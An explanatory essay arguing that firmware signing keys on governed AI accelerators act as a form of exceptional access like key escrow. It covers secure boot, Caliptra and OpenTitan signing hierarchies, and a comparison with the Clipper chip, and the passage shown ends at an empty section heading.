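# Firmware signing keys as a remaining form of exceptional access to governed AI chips

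## How a chip decides which firmware to run

AI accelerators are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. They depend on firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's own controllers and starts and manages the hardware. Leading designs run only firmware that carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. Manufacturers introduced this check to keep out malicious code. Researchers and some legislators now want firmware to enforce rules on chips after sale, especially chips sold abroad. The signature check would then also determine which rules a chip enforces.

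Suppose a US company exports an accelerator whose firmware stops the chip unless the owner loads a new licence from a regulator every three months. A year later, the company signs a new version of the firmware, which might remove the licence check so that the chip runs without limit, or might shorten the licence term to two weeks. The chip tests the signature in the same way for either version and runs the firmware if the signature is valid. It does not compare the new rule with the old one or check whether the regulator consented, so it will accept a change to the licence rule from whoever can have an update signed.

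The case closely follows a published design from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). The paper describes a minimal form of "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a licence that has not run out. Each licence grants a number of clock cycles rather than a period of time. The example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about eight days; three months of continuous work would take roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence that names that chip, has a higher serial number than any licence already used, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature. The firmware then records the serial number, so that the licence cannot be reused, and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches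 zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

All of that logic is firmware. Petrie also puts the public key the chip uses to verify the regulator's signature inside the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from tampering.

### From the build server to the running chip

The vendor's build server compiles an update's source code into a binary image and gives it a version number. The vendor's tools then compute a hash of the image, a short fingerprint of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a quite different hash, and if the hash function is sound, there is no practical way to make two files with the same hash.

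The vendor signs the hash. Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys: a secret signing key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which can check them but cannot produce them. For an image *m* with hash H(*m*), the vendor computes

σ = Sign(signing key, H(*m*))

and ships σ along with the image. A device that holds the public key recomputes H(*m*) from the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ), which returns yes or no. A yes establishes that somebody with the use of the signing key signed exactly this file. It does not establish that the code is safe, that the vendor's management approved it or that the licence check is still in there.

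The signed file needs no protection in transit, since any alteration makes the signature fail. It can travel through a website, a reseller or a memory stick. For chips already sold, the owner or the data centre's operator usually has to install it. Owners will willingly install a version that drops a licence rule, but they will need some pressure to install one that adds a rule. Petrie suggests a legal duty to update, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a stronger arrangement in which a security module on every data-centre AI chip blocks operation unless the firmware is valid and up to date. The stated purpose is to force the repair of security flaws, but the module would also force any other change in the same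 signed file.

An attacker might be able to rewrite the memory that holds the installed image, so the check at start-up has to begin in the root of trust, the small, hard-to-change part of a chip that stores or recognises the accepted public keys. On Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, this is a dedicated processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts from immutable read-only memory inside the GPU and must establish a chain of trust before any other firmware runs. In a chain of trust, code that has passed the check then checks the code after it. This procedure, which lets a device run only firmware with a valid signature, is called secure boot.

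*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, reconstructs the boot order, partly from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. In its account, a separate Microchip controller starts first on boards that have one, followed by the FSP, the GPU System Processor (GSP), and then another security engine called SEC2. The Microchip controller and the FSP's read-only code both authenticate the FSP's firmware. The driver on the host computer then sends the FSP a command, and the FSP copies in the GSP's first-stage image and verifies its signature. The GSP hands over to SEC2 inside the hardware, and outsiders don't know the exact sequence. A single accelerator therefore contains several processors with their own firmware, which matters when judging a signing arrangement.

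Other vendors use different components for the same purpose. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's Ascend chips, the vendor embeds a root key in the chip's fuses during manufacture. Each time the chip starts, a control processor verifies that the firmware image was signed with the manufacturer's root key.

A valid signature stays valid, and this leaves an easy way round any new rule: reinstall last year's firmware, whose signature is as good as ever. Rollback protection closes that route. The device stores a minimum version number and accepts an image only if

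Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ) = yes, and version(*m*) ≥ stored minimum.

The stored minimum can only rise. Chip makers can ensure this with electronic fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore. Petrie would have the factory raise the minimum on new chips and have owners raise it on old ones when they first install the licensing firmware. Regulators could then ask for proof through an attestation, a report on the chip's state that the chip signs with a device key. NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 accelerator, which Petrie quotes, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation among the chip's features. Customers already face limits of this sort. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, returning to HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" on systems that use its Secure AI features with version 1.8.0 or later. That wording alone does not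 prove that a fuse enforces the limit.

Rollback protection restrains the chip's owner but not the signer, who can give the old unlicensed code a higher version number and sign it again.

### What manufacture fixes and what can change later

The parts of such a chip differ considerably in how much anyone can change them after the chip leaves the factory. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual products vary.

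| Part | After manufacture | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only start-up code | Fixed | Nobody, short of physical attack |
| Vendor's public key, or a hash of it | Fixed, though some chips can revoke one key and move to another | The vendor, within limits set at manufacture |
| Device's own identity key | Fixed | Nobody |
| Minimum firmware version | Can only rise | Whoever controls the vendor's signed update process |
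| Firmware, including a licence check, a usage meter or the regulator's public key | Replaceable | Whoever can have a new version signed and installed |

The last row holds nearly everything a regulator would care about, and the rows above it mainly ensure that only the signer can change it. Petrie recommends that chip manufacturers not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. In the firmware design, however, the manufacturer could replace the regulator's public key in the next release. A later hardware design by Petrie avoids this by wiring the key for checking licences into read-only memory, but it requires a new chip.

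### The rules proposed for AI chips

Here, a governance rule is a restriction that firmware enforces, or a report that it makes, for someone other than the chip's owner. Many other governance methods, such as customs data and site inspections, need no firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by function and readiness for deployment. Most of the proposals that involve firmware fall under licensing, location and workload.

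Licensing covers Petrie's scheme and similar ones. CNAS proposed "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. Ansari describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance instead of stopping.

Location verification means checking whether a chip is in the place listed on its export papers. In the method that now gets most attention, a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of method. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said that only physical inspection and this ping-based method met their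 criteria, and that inspection never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. He added that the ping-based method has serious limitations too.

Workload reporting would let an outsider learn something about what a chip has computed. One proposal is to count arithmetic operations. The H100 already has performance counters for this, but Ansari notes that its designers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Another proposal, which Ansari credits to Shavit, is for firmware to periodically save a snapshot of the model in training and hash it. Inspectors could later check a developer's account of the training run against the logged hashes.

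Location tracking is the furthest along politically. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to add security mechanisms to the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible examples. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). In November 2026, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, also plans a stricter bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately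 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. His bill would bring the three-month case above much closer to law.

The main reason to put such rules in firmware is speed. Petrie guessed that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case an update could reach new and already-sold chips within a year. Hardware changes would take far longer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) allowed one to four years to add new components to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. These estimates are rough, but the difference is large enough that firmware would still be faster even if they were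 off by a good deal.

Firmware is also harder to replace than ordinary software, because of secure boot, and easier to revise than silicon. Ease of revision matters to people who expect export rules and AI to keep changing, and CNAS lists being able to deploy new export regulations through a software update as one of the attractions. But Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors may find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does, and that nobody can add a rule without substantial help from the company that signs the firmware, because an update must carry an accepted signature.

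### Exceptional access and key escrow

Supporters generally deny that these schemes amount to a back door. CNAS holds that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". As quoted, the clause limits what the Act requires, but it does not stop a vendor from building such a mechanism or affect the vendor's ability to sign new firmware.

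Firmware signing keys may remain as a form of exceptional access to governed AI chips. The term comes from the older dispute over encryption and means a built-in way for an authorised outsider to override a system's protection without the user's cooperation. Police and intelligence agencies have sought such access for decades to read encrypted messages and stored data. Designers include it deliberately, unlike the flaws that intruders exploit.

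Key escrow is one way of providing exceptional access. A third party, the escrow agent, stores a key or part of one and releases it when an authorized party asks, as in the US government's Clipper chip of the 1990s. The user carries on as normal and may never learn that anyone has used the key. The agent can release what it holds from the day it is stored, even if no request ever comes.

Whoever can get a firmware update signed can remove, loosen or tighten any governance rule the firmware enforces, on every chip that accepts the signature and installs the update. The signer therefore has a form of exceptional access comparable to an escrow agent's, though it allows changing rules rather than reading data. This is true even in a design with no escrowed key and no kill switch.

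## Finding every key that can change a governance rule

An accelerator usually accepts signatures from more than one party. A reviewer who examines only the vendor's main firmware key can therefore miss a way around a rule through a network card or a debugging port. Judging a signing arrangement requires an inventory of keys, and a reliable way to build one is to pick a single governance rule and work backwards to every key that can change it.

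The licence check, for example, depends on the code that reads the licence, the public key that code uses, the counter that holds the remaining allowance, and whatever loaded the code when the chip started. For each of these, the auditor finds out whose signature would let somebody alter it. The auditor then asks what makes the chip accept that signer's key and who could change that. The search ends at parts that nobody can alter after manufacture, such as read-only code.

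Five questions apply to each key along the way:

1. Who holds it? The answer should include the staff and machines that can make the key produce a signature. Many companies keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. That gives little protection if a poorly guarded build server can send it anything to sign.
2. What can it change? Some keys can replace all the firmware on a chip, while others can only issue a licence or open a debug port.
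3. Which devices does it reach? A vendor may use one key for a whole product line or a different key for each batch. Some signers can also single out one chip. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, which documents an open-source root-of-trust design, a signer can tie a signature to all or part of a device's identifier.
4. Can the owner refuse? Leaving an update uninstalled may cost the owner nothing, or the chip may stop working without it.
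5. Can anyone revoke it? The chip needs a way to stop accepting the key, and somebody needs the authority to use it.

It helps to draw the result as a diagram, with an arrow from key A to key B wherever a message signed with A can add, replace or disable B. Whoever holds A can do whatever B authorizes, or prevent it, even if the path from A to B runs through several other keys.

### How the firmware key overrides the licence key

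Petrie's 2024 offline-licensing design is a good first case because it relies mainly on two keys: the vendor's, which signs firmware, and the regulator's, which signs licences. The hardware holds the vendor's public key, but the regulator's public key is inside the signed firmware file. Whoever controls the vendor's signing key can therefore replace the regulator's key, so the diagram has an arrow from the firmware key to the licence key.

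The vendor can sign an image that replaces the regulator's public key and changes nothing else. A chip that installs it will accept licences from whoever holds the matching private key and reject the regulator's. The vendor could also sign an image that never halts the chip, or one whose meter counts only one in every thousand clock cycles. With that meter, Petrie's example licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would last about 21 years of continuous work instead of eight days.

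A regulator cannot alter the firmware through anything it writes in a licence. It can stop issuing licences, but this affects only chips whose firmware still requires them.

To guard against theft of the licence key, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence. This would make licences harder to forge, but it would not weaken the vendor's control over the licence check, since a firmware update with one signature could still replace all the group's keys. He also warns that an attacker might steal the firmware key or persuade an employee to slip in modified firmware.

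If the chip's attestation report included a hash of its firmware, a regulator could see that the firmware had changed, though not what the new code did. The regulator would also need to know that the report came from a real chip. In Petrie's scheme, the manufacturer keeps the record of each device's public key, so a dishonest manufacturer could vouch for reports from devices that do not exist. The inventory should therefore include the key or database that certifies device identities, even though it cannot alter any firmware.

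Petrie's later hardware design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would prevent a firmware signer from making an unlicensed chip run. Thousands of small circuits would be spread across the chip, each with the licensing public key wired into it. Each circuit generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and blocks an essential operation when its allowance runs out. The firmware may carry numbers out and licences in, but the design treats everything outside the circuits as untrusted. A firmware signer could still stop the chip by failing to deliver licences. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

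But nobody can replace a public key wired into silicon. If the authoriser lost every copy of the matching private key, the chips would stop working for good. A thief with a copy could license any chip built with that public key. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### The power to change the list of signers

In the 2024 design, the firmware key takes precedence over the licence key because its holder can change which licence signer the chip accepts. At every level of a signing arrangement, whoever can change the accepted signers similarly has more power than the signers. If a chip accepts firmware from any signer on a list, one signer can do a great deal of damage, but the others can publish a repair and perhaps revoke the offender's key. Someone who can edit the list can add their own key, gain every power a signer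 has, and then remove everyone who might undo the damage. This edit determines who approves every later update, but it need not change any governance rule, so a reviewer who compares only the old and new rules could miss it.

For these reasons, the power to edit the list of signers outranks every other power in the inventory. The list can be hard to find because few designs label it as one. It may be a row of fuses, a signed configuration file, or a set of certificates. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of security hardware in cars, describes the common certificate arrangement, in which a root key under the carmaker's control authorises intermediate keys that sign the firmware. Whoever controls the root key can therefore choose who signs firmware, even if the root key never signs any itself.

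Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that enforces guarantees about AI workloads. An update would need approval from enough of a set of stakeholders named in advance, and different kinds of update could need different stakeholders. An update could also change the rules for accepting later ones. A designer who adopts this scheme should protect that kind of update most heavily. If changing the list of stakeholders takes fewer approvals than changing a guarantee, a small group can change the list first and then the guarantee.

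### Keys elsewhere on the board

Petrie and Aarne also point out that several manufacturers make the components on an accelerator, and that each component typically has its own firmware. They see this as an opportunity, since a component maker could add governance logic without the main chip designer's help. If so, the component maker could also remove that logic.

The network card is one possible place for such logic, since data passes through it on the way to other accelerators. Even when the rule sits elsewhere, the card may matter because its firmware could delay or drop the challenge or the reply in a location check. A delay would only make the chip look further away than it is, but lost replies might count as a failed check.

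The management controller is a small computer on the server board that operators use to start, monitor and update the machine remotely. In some designs it delivers firmware to the accelerator at each start. The controller can then withhold a new image or supply an older one that the chip still accepts, though it cannot forge a signature. Some servers also have a separate device that serves as the root of trust for the whole machine. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of flaws in root-of-trust code, describes OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware stack for such devices. They check the firmware of the server's other components before letting them start, so whoever signs the device's own firmware could keep an accelerator switched off.

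Debug access could let someone change a governance rule without installing new firmware. Engineers use debug ports to find faults, and on many processors an open port lets them read and change memory directly. The start-up specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, has two procedures for opening a debug port. During manufacture, the requester supplies a 256-bit secret, and the chip compares the secret's hash with a value in the fuses. On a finished product, the requester names one of eight levels of access, and the chip returns its own identifier and a 48-byte random challenge that the requester must answer. Caliptra clears its secrets when the port opens and records the debug state in its certificates, so a remote verifier could detect the change. A licence check that runs entirely on the chip has no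 remote verifier, so an auditor should find out whether any debug level gives access to the processor that enforces the check.

The table gives the usual answers to the five questions. An auditor of a real product would replace each with an answer specific to that product.

| Key or authority | Usual holder | What it can change | Devices it reaches | Can the owner refuse? | Can anyone revoke it? |
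|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root firmware key | Chip vendor | Any rule in firmware, and which delegated keys count | All chips made with that root | By not installing the update, unless the chip or the law requires it | Only if the factory provided a spare key |
| Delegated firmware key | Vendor's product team or a supplier | Rules in the firmware it may sign | One product line or component | As above | The root key's holder, if the chip checks for revocation |
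| Network card firmware key | Card maker | Rules on the card, and traffic that other rules need | Servers with that card | Often, by not updating or by replacing the card | Depends on the maker |
| Management controller or server root-of-trust key | Server maker or data-centre operator | Which valid firmware the accelerator receives, and whether it starts | Servers of that design | Often, since the operator may hold the key | Depends on the server design |
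| Debug-unlock authorisation | Chip vendor or factory | Possibly anything in memory | One chip at a time, if each chip issues its own challenge | Usually, if it requires physical access | Depends on the chip |
| Device-identity certificate key | Chip vendor | No rule, but it can make false reports look genuine | All chips whose reports depend on it | Rarely | Verifiers can stop accepting its certificates |
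| Licence-signing key | Regulator | Whether and for how long a chip runs | Chips that hold its public key | Only by leaving the chip idle | Firmware signer in Petrie's 2024 design; nobody if the key is in silicon |
| Power to change the list of signers | Whoever controls the root key, key fuses or owner configuration | Who holds the powers above | All chips that accept the change | Only if the change needs the owner's signature | Only someone with equal power |

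### Two signatures on one file: Caliptra

In a vendor-only design, the chip checks one company's signature, and an owner who dislikes an update can only decline to install it. Caliptra gives the owner a key as well. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, now at revision 2.1, requires both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. At start-up, the read-only code does roughly the following:

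1. It hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware, and stops if the result differs from the hash that the factory put in the fuses.
2. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner's fuses, if anyone has set them.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the vendor key in use.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's signature, then the hashes of the code itself.
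5. It compares the firmware's version with the stored minimum, unless the chip maker has disabled rollback protection.

The condition in step 2 matters because an owner can veto firmware only if the owner's fuses are set. If they are blank, the chip takes the owner's public key from the firmware file and accepts any key with a matching signature. A vendor could create an "owner" key and sign the firmware with both that key and its own. The chip would include the new key's hash in its certificates, so a remote verifier could detect that the key isn't the owner's, but the firmware would still run.

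The vendor's part of the list can lose keys but not gain them, because the fuses fix a hash of the complete list. That list has room for four keys of a conventional type and either four or 32 of a type meant to resist quantum computers. The owner's key and any revocations go into fuses that can be burned after the chip leaves the factory, and CHIPS Alliance lets each chip maker decide who may burn them. Whoever passes a check that the specification does not define can therefore change the list of signers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires secure boot to allow keys to be revoked or rotated, and gives the example of customers' keys invalidating suppliers' keys. The maker of a given Caliptra chip would have to confirm whether it works that way.

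An auditor must also check which firmware the two signatures cover. Chip makers can use Caliptra in a "passive" mode, in which it authenticates only its own firmware and records hashes of the rest. In the newer "subsystem" mode, it also authorises the chip's other firmware against a signed manifest. A licence check would probably be in that other firmware, so on a chip in passive mode, the owner's signature on Caliptra's code might give the owner no control over the check.

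### Separate signatures on separate stages: OpenTitan

OpenTitan divides firmware signing between two parties. The "Silicon Creator", whose public keys go into the chip during manufacture, signs a stage named ROM_EXT. The "Silicon Owner" signs everything that runs after it. The chip's read-only code checks ROM_EXT against the creator's keys, and ROM_EXT checks the next stage against the owner's. Only the owner can change during the chip's life.

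OpenTitan's draft transfer protocol gives each owner several keys. The owner key signs a configuration that lists an unlock key, an activate key, and the application keys that sign the owner's firmware. Whoever holds the owner key can therefore decide which keys can sign firmware for the owner's part of the chip. OpenTitan treats the owner key as the most valuable and suggests keeping it offline, with several people needed to use it. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* reproduces a source code comment that confirms this ranking. If a command fails the check against the activate or unlock key, the chip tries the owner key instead.

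To sell the chip to a known buyer, the seller signs an unlock command that contains the buyer's public key and a random number from the chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old command. After a restart, the chip will accept a new configuration only from that buyer. The buyer writes the configuration, signs it with the new owner key, and installs firmware signed with one of the new application keys. If the firmware starts correctly, the buyer signs an activation command and the chip locks to its new owner. If not, the chip returns to the seller's settings and the buyer can try again.

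A thief who stole the unlock key could transfer the chip to a new owner, so the current owner can restrict the key. One setting lets the key unlock the chip only for changes by the same owner. Another stops the key from unlocking the chip and makes the chip accept only newer configurations signed by the same owner.

The buyer and seller need no help from the manufacturer. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a more general specification, lets the creator approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but not unlock a chip that has an owner. But ROM_EXT performs all these checks, and after manufacture the creator could still sign a new version that ignores the owner's configuration, though somebody would have to install it. The general specification also permits a fixed-owner variant that stores the owner's keys inside ROM_EXT, so the creator's signature covers them, just as the vendor's signature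 covers the regulator's key in Petrie's 2024 design.

### What an owner's countersignature is good for

Suppose a chip requires signatures from both vendor and owner, and the owner's key is fixed in the fuses. An update that cuts the licence term from three months to two weeks cannot run until the owner signs it. This holds whether the vendor wrote the update willingly, a government ordered it, or a thief used the vendor's key. A cloud company with thousands of accelerators has good reason to want that protection. It can also test a new version before its machines will accept it.

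A regulator gets much less from the arrangement. The chip accepts an update when

vendor signs = yes, and owner signs = yes.

If an update removes the licence check, the owner will gladly sign it, so the rule depends on the vendor alone, as it would without the second signature. If the update tightens the check, an unwilling owner can block it. The countersignature therefore protects the owner from new restrictions but does not help preserve a rule meant to bind the owner. It could make such a rule harder to maintain, because the owner could refuse a fix for a flaw that lets chips run unlicensed. A regulator could respond by issuing licences only to chips with recent firmware, so an owner who refused the fix could not get new licences for those chips.

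OpenTitan divides firmware signing between the chip's creator and its owner. A licence check in the owner's stages would restrain nobody, because the owner could sign a version without it. The check would have to be in the creator's stage, where only the creator could remove it. In either design, a rule that binds the owner needs a signer who is neither the owner nor the vendor, such as a regulator or an independent body whose approval the chip also requires.

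### What NVIDIA has published

According to NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, a device called the CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may boot from it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies the device as Microchip's CEC1736, a root of trust outside the GPU. The GPU also has its own security processor, so an inventory for these boards needs entries for both, plus one for whoever signs the Microchip controller's firmware.

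According to the same study, NVIDIA typically bundles firmware for the GPU System Processor with its driver releases. An owner who installs a new driver for its bug fixes or speed may therefore also receive new signed firmware, and refusing the firmware could mean going without the driver.

These accounts confirm signature checks, rollback protection and key revocation. They do not establish how many signing keys exist, which staff or systems can use them, who can trigger a revocation, what authorises debug access, or whether a customer can add a key. Petrie calls the public documentation on AI chips' security features "quite limited" and could not tell how much secure memory an H100 has left for recording used licences.

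The Caliptra specification lists six NVIDIA employees as contributors, so some of the company's engineers know the two-signature approach well, but this isn't evidence that any current NVIDIA GPU uses it. A regulator who wanted to rely on a firmware rule in these chips would have to get the missing answers from NVIDIA, probably as a condition of approving the design.

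## Is the signer an escrow agent?

The argument that a firmware signer resembles an escrow agent has four steps.

1. The governance rule is in firmware. A rule wired into silicon, like the licence check in Petrie's 2025 hardware design, is beyond the signer's reach.
2. The chip runs any firmware that has an accepted signature and a high enough version number, whatever the code does.
3. The signer can therefore remove the rule, extend it or retarget it. An extension might add a location report to a licence check. To retarget the check, the signer could have the firmware read the chip's serial number and demand licences only from the 400 chips that one customer owns.
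4. Taking escrowed keys and kill switches out of the design does not change any of this.

Step 4 is the one people dispute. In a design with no escrowed key or kill switch, nobody has stored a secret for reading the owner's data, and nobody can stop the chip with a command. But the kill switch may be absent only from the current firmware, and the next signed version could halt the chip on a chosen date.

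Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, made a similar point about phones and computers in Freedom to Tinker's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016), written while the FBI was trying to make Apple produce altered iPhone software. He argued that nearly all personal devices already have a backdoor, because they automatically install software updates that carry the right signature. A government could demand the signing keys, as the US government had demanded the master keys of Lavabit, an email provider. If tamper-resistant hardware kept the company from copying its keys, the government could instead order it to sign a particular file and keep quiet about it. Protecting a key from theft therefore does not stop someone who can give orders to its holder. Ford proposed witness cosigning, which would leave the vendor able to sign updates but make each signing public.

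In 2015 a White House working group listed possible ways into encrypted devices. According to SC Media, one was to insert law enforcement software into a targeted device, and another was remote access that needed several parties, each with part of a key. The group therefore treated altered software and split keys as alternative means to the same end. It recommended neither and instead drew up principles, including that the government should have no "golden keys" to data (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2015).

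### How the Clipper chip's escrow worked

The White House (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a way to give telephone users strong encryption while still letting police carry out lawful wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) designed the scheme in a hurry after learning that AT&T planned to sell a telephone encryption device.

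Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit unit key. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary session key. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key and sent it with the call in a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field". The field also held the 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and the chip encrypted the whole field with a family key shared by all compatible chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid field.

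Anyone who had the unit key could therefore recover the session key and listen. To keep any one office from holding that power, the government split each unit key *K* into two 80-bit components:

*K* = *K*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *K*<sub>2</sub>

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If the components are random and independent, someone who has only *K*<sub>1</sub> would still have to search all 2<sup>80</sup> possible keys. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two escrow agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division.

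Harris (1994), in *Statement of Jo Ann Harris*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Justice Department, explained how the agents would release a key:

1. Investigators with a court-ordered wiretap run the scrambled call through a "decrypt processor", a specially equipped computer that reads the chip's serial number.
2. They send both escrow agents a request that identifies the investigators and the chip, certifies that the wiretap is lawful, and gives its legal basis and end date.
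3. A government attorney confirms the authorisation.
4. Each agent sends its component, and the processor combines the two and decrypts calls made with that chip.
5. When the wiretap's authorisation ends, the processor loses the ability to decrypt them.

The agents would log their transactions electronically for audit, and the government's wiretap reports to Congress would include the cases in which the agents released a key.

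The government had invited comments on the standard in July 1993, before it named the agents or published these procedures. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports 298 comments from industry and individuals, nearly all opposed. Some commenters said the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. Both agents it later chose belonged to the executive branch. Objections to the secret encryption algorithm appeared in 208 of the comments. One industry organisation pointed out that disclosing a device's unit key could expose everything the device had ever encrypted or ever would. NIST replied that controls on the use of unit keys were a matter for escrow procedures, outside the standard.

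Another commenter noticed that the chip did not enforce the division between the two agents. The factory loaded both components in a single session, so the agent who entered the second could read the first. NIST conceded that two-party control had not been a design criterion for the chip and said that administrative controls would provide it. Firmware signing can have the same weakness. If a vendor's policy requires two executives to approve each release but its chips check only one signature, anyone who gets around the policy can sign alone.

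Blaze found that with about 65,000 tries, a user could produce an access field that the receiving chip would accept but that was useless to police. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the system. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) nevertheless remained in effect until October 2015.

### The two powers compared

| | Clipper's escrow agents | Firmware signer |
|---|---|---|
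| Past data or future behaviour | A device's encrypted calls, past and future | What a chip does after installing an update |
| One target or many | One chip per request | Every chip that accepts the signature, or a chosen few |
| Disclosure or change | Disclose a key; the device works as before | Change how the device works |
| Trace left behind | The agents' logs and reports to Congress | A signed file, and perhaps a changed attestation report |
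| Delivery to the device | None needed | Somebody must install the file |

The signer least resembles an escrow agent in its access to past data. An agency that had recorded a suspect's calls for years could have decrypted them all with one unit key. New firmware cannot recover a computation that finished last month unless the chip still holds the data, and an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Altered software could help the FBI reach old messages on a phone because the phone keeps them in permanent storage.

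The signer's power is broader than an escrow agent's. Stealing one Clipper unit key would have exposed one device, but a firmware image with no device restriction runs on every chip that accepts the signing key. A single signing key is therefore closer to the escrow agents' whole database than to any one key in it. The signer can still target a single chip by writing its serial number into the code or, on designs like OpenTitan, by tying the signature to that device.

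The escrow agents could only disclose a number, whereas a signer can change what a machine does. A mistake in a licence counter could therefore stop a whole data centre without any bad intent. But somebody has to write and test the new code for any such change. A thief with the signing key but not the source code would find it hard to make a subtle change to a licence rule, although signing an image that fails to start would take little skill.

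A Clipper user could not tell from the telephone that the agents had released its key. Signed firmware leaves better evidence, since a copy of the file proves that somebody used the signing key, but somebody has to keep a copy and show it to others. Ford noted that the FBI could have kept an altered iPhone offline, so that the phone could not have reported the new software. The Clipper procedures provided for logging key releases and reporting them to a legislature. A vendor has no such duty for its signatures unless a regulator imposes one.

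The signer's main practical limit is that a signed file must still reach the chip. Police with a recording of a call needed nothing further from the telephone, whereas a data centre's operator can keep an unwanted file off its machines. Some proposed rules would weaken this protection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists, as a benefit of offline licensing, that it would force users to keep updating their chips so that vendors could patch security flaws. It also describes limits on communication between chips, with settings that the exporter could update. CNAS contrasts such mechanisms with Clipper, whose backdoor let officials read private data. That contrast is fair about reading data, but it does not cover the power to change the limits.

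Clipper's designers wanted a mechanism that no one could revise. When commenters asked for a cheaper software version, NIST answered that secure software escrow had proved hard to design because software is easy to change. Firmware is also easy to change, but secure boot lets only the signer change it.

### Which criticisms of escrow apply to signing

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known case against exceptional access in *Keys under doormats* (2015). The group included many of the computer scientists who had examined key escrow in 1997. They described three general problems, which apply to firmware signing to very different degrees.

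Exceptional access would force designers to give up forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each decryption key right after use so that a later theft cannot expose earlier data. This loss matters little for signing, because a signing key does not decrypt anything.

Access mechanisms would also make systems more complex, and complexity leads to security flaws. AI chips already have an update mechanism, so signing adds little complexity. The governance rule does add code, however, and a flaw in that code could affect every chip that runs it.

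The third problem, that whoever stores the access keys becomes a target for attackers, applies almost unchanged to firmware signers. A stolen signing key would give the thief the vendor's power over every chip that accepts it. Abelson and colleagues argued that escrow agents could not practically keep keys offline or split them among several holders, as engineers normally would with such valuable secrets, because police need access so quickly. But most firmware releases can wait a few days, so a vendor could do both, although this would be harder for emergency repairs.

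Abelson and colleagues thought legal jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. If one government can demand access, others will ask for it too, and a company that sells worldwide has no neutral way to choose between them. A chip vendor with one signing key and customers in many countries faces much the same problem.

### Custody of the licence key

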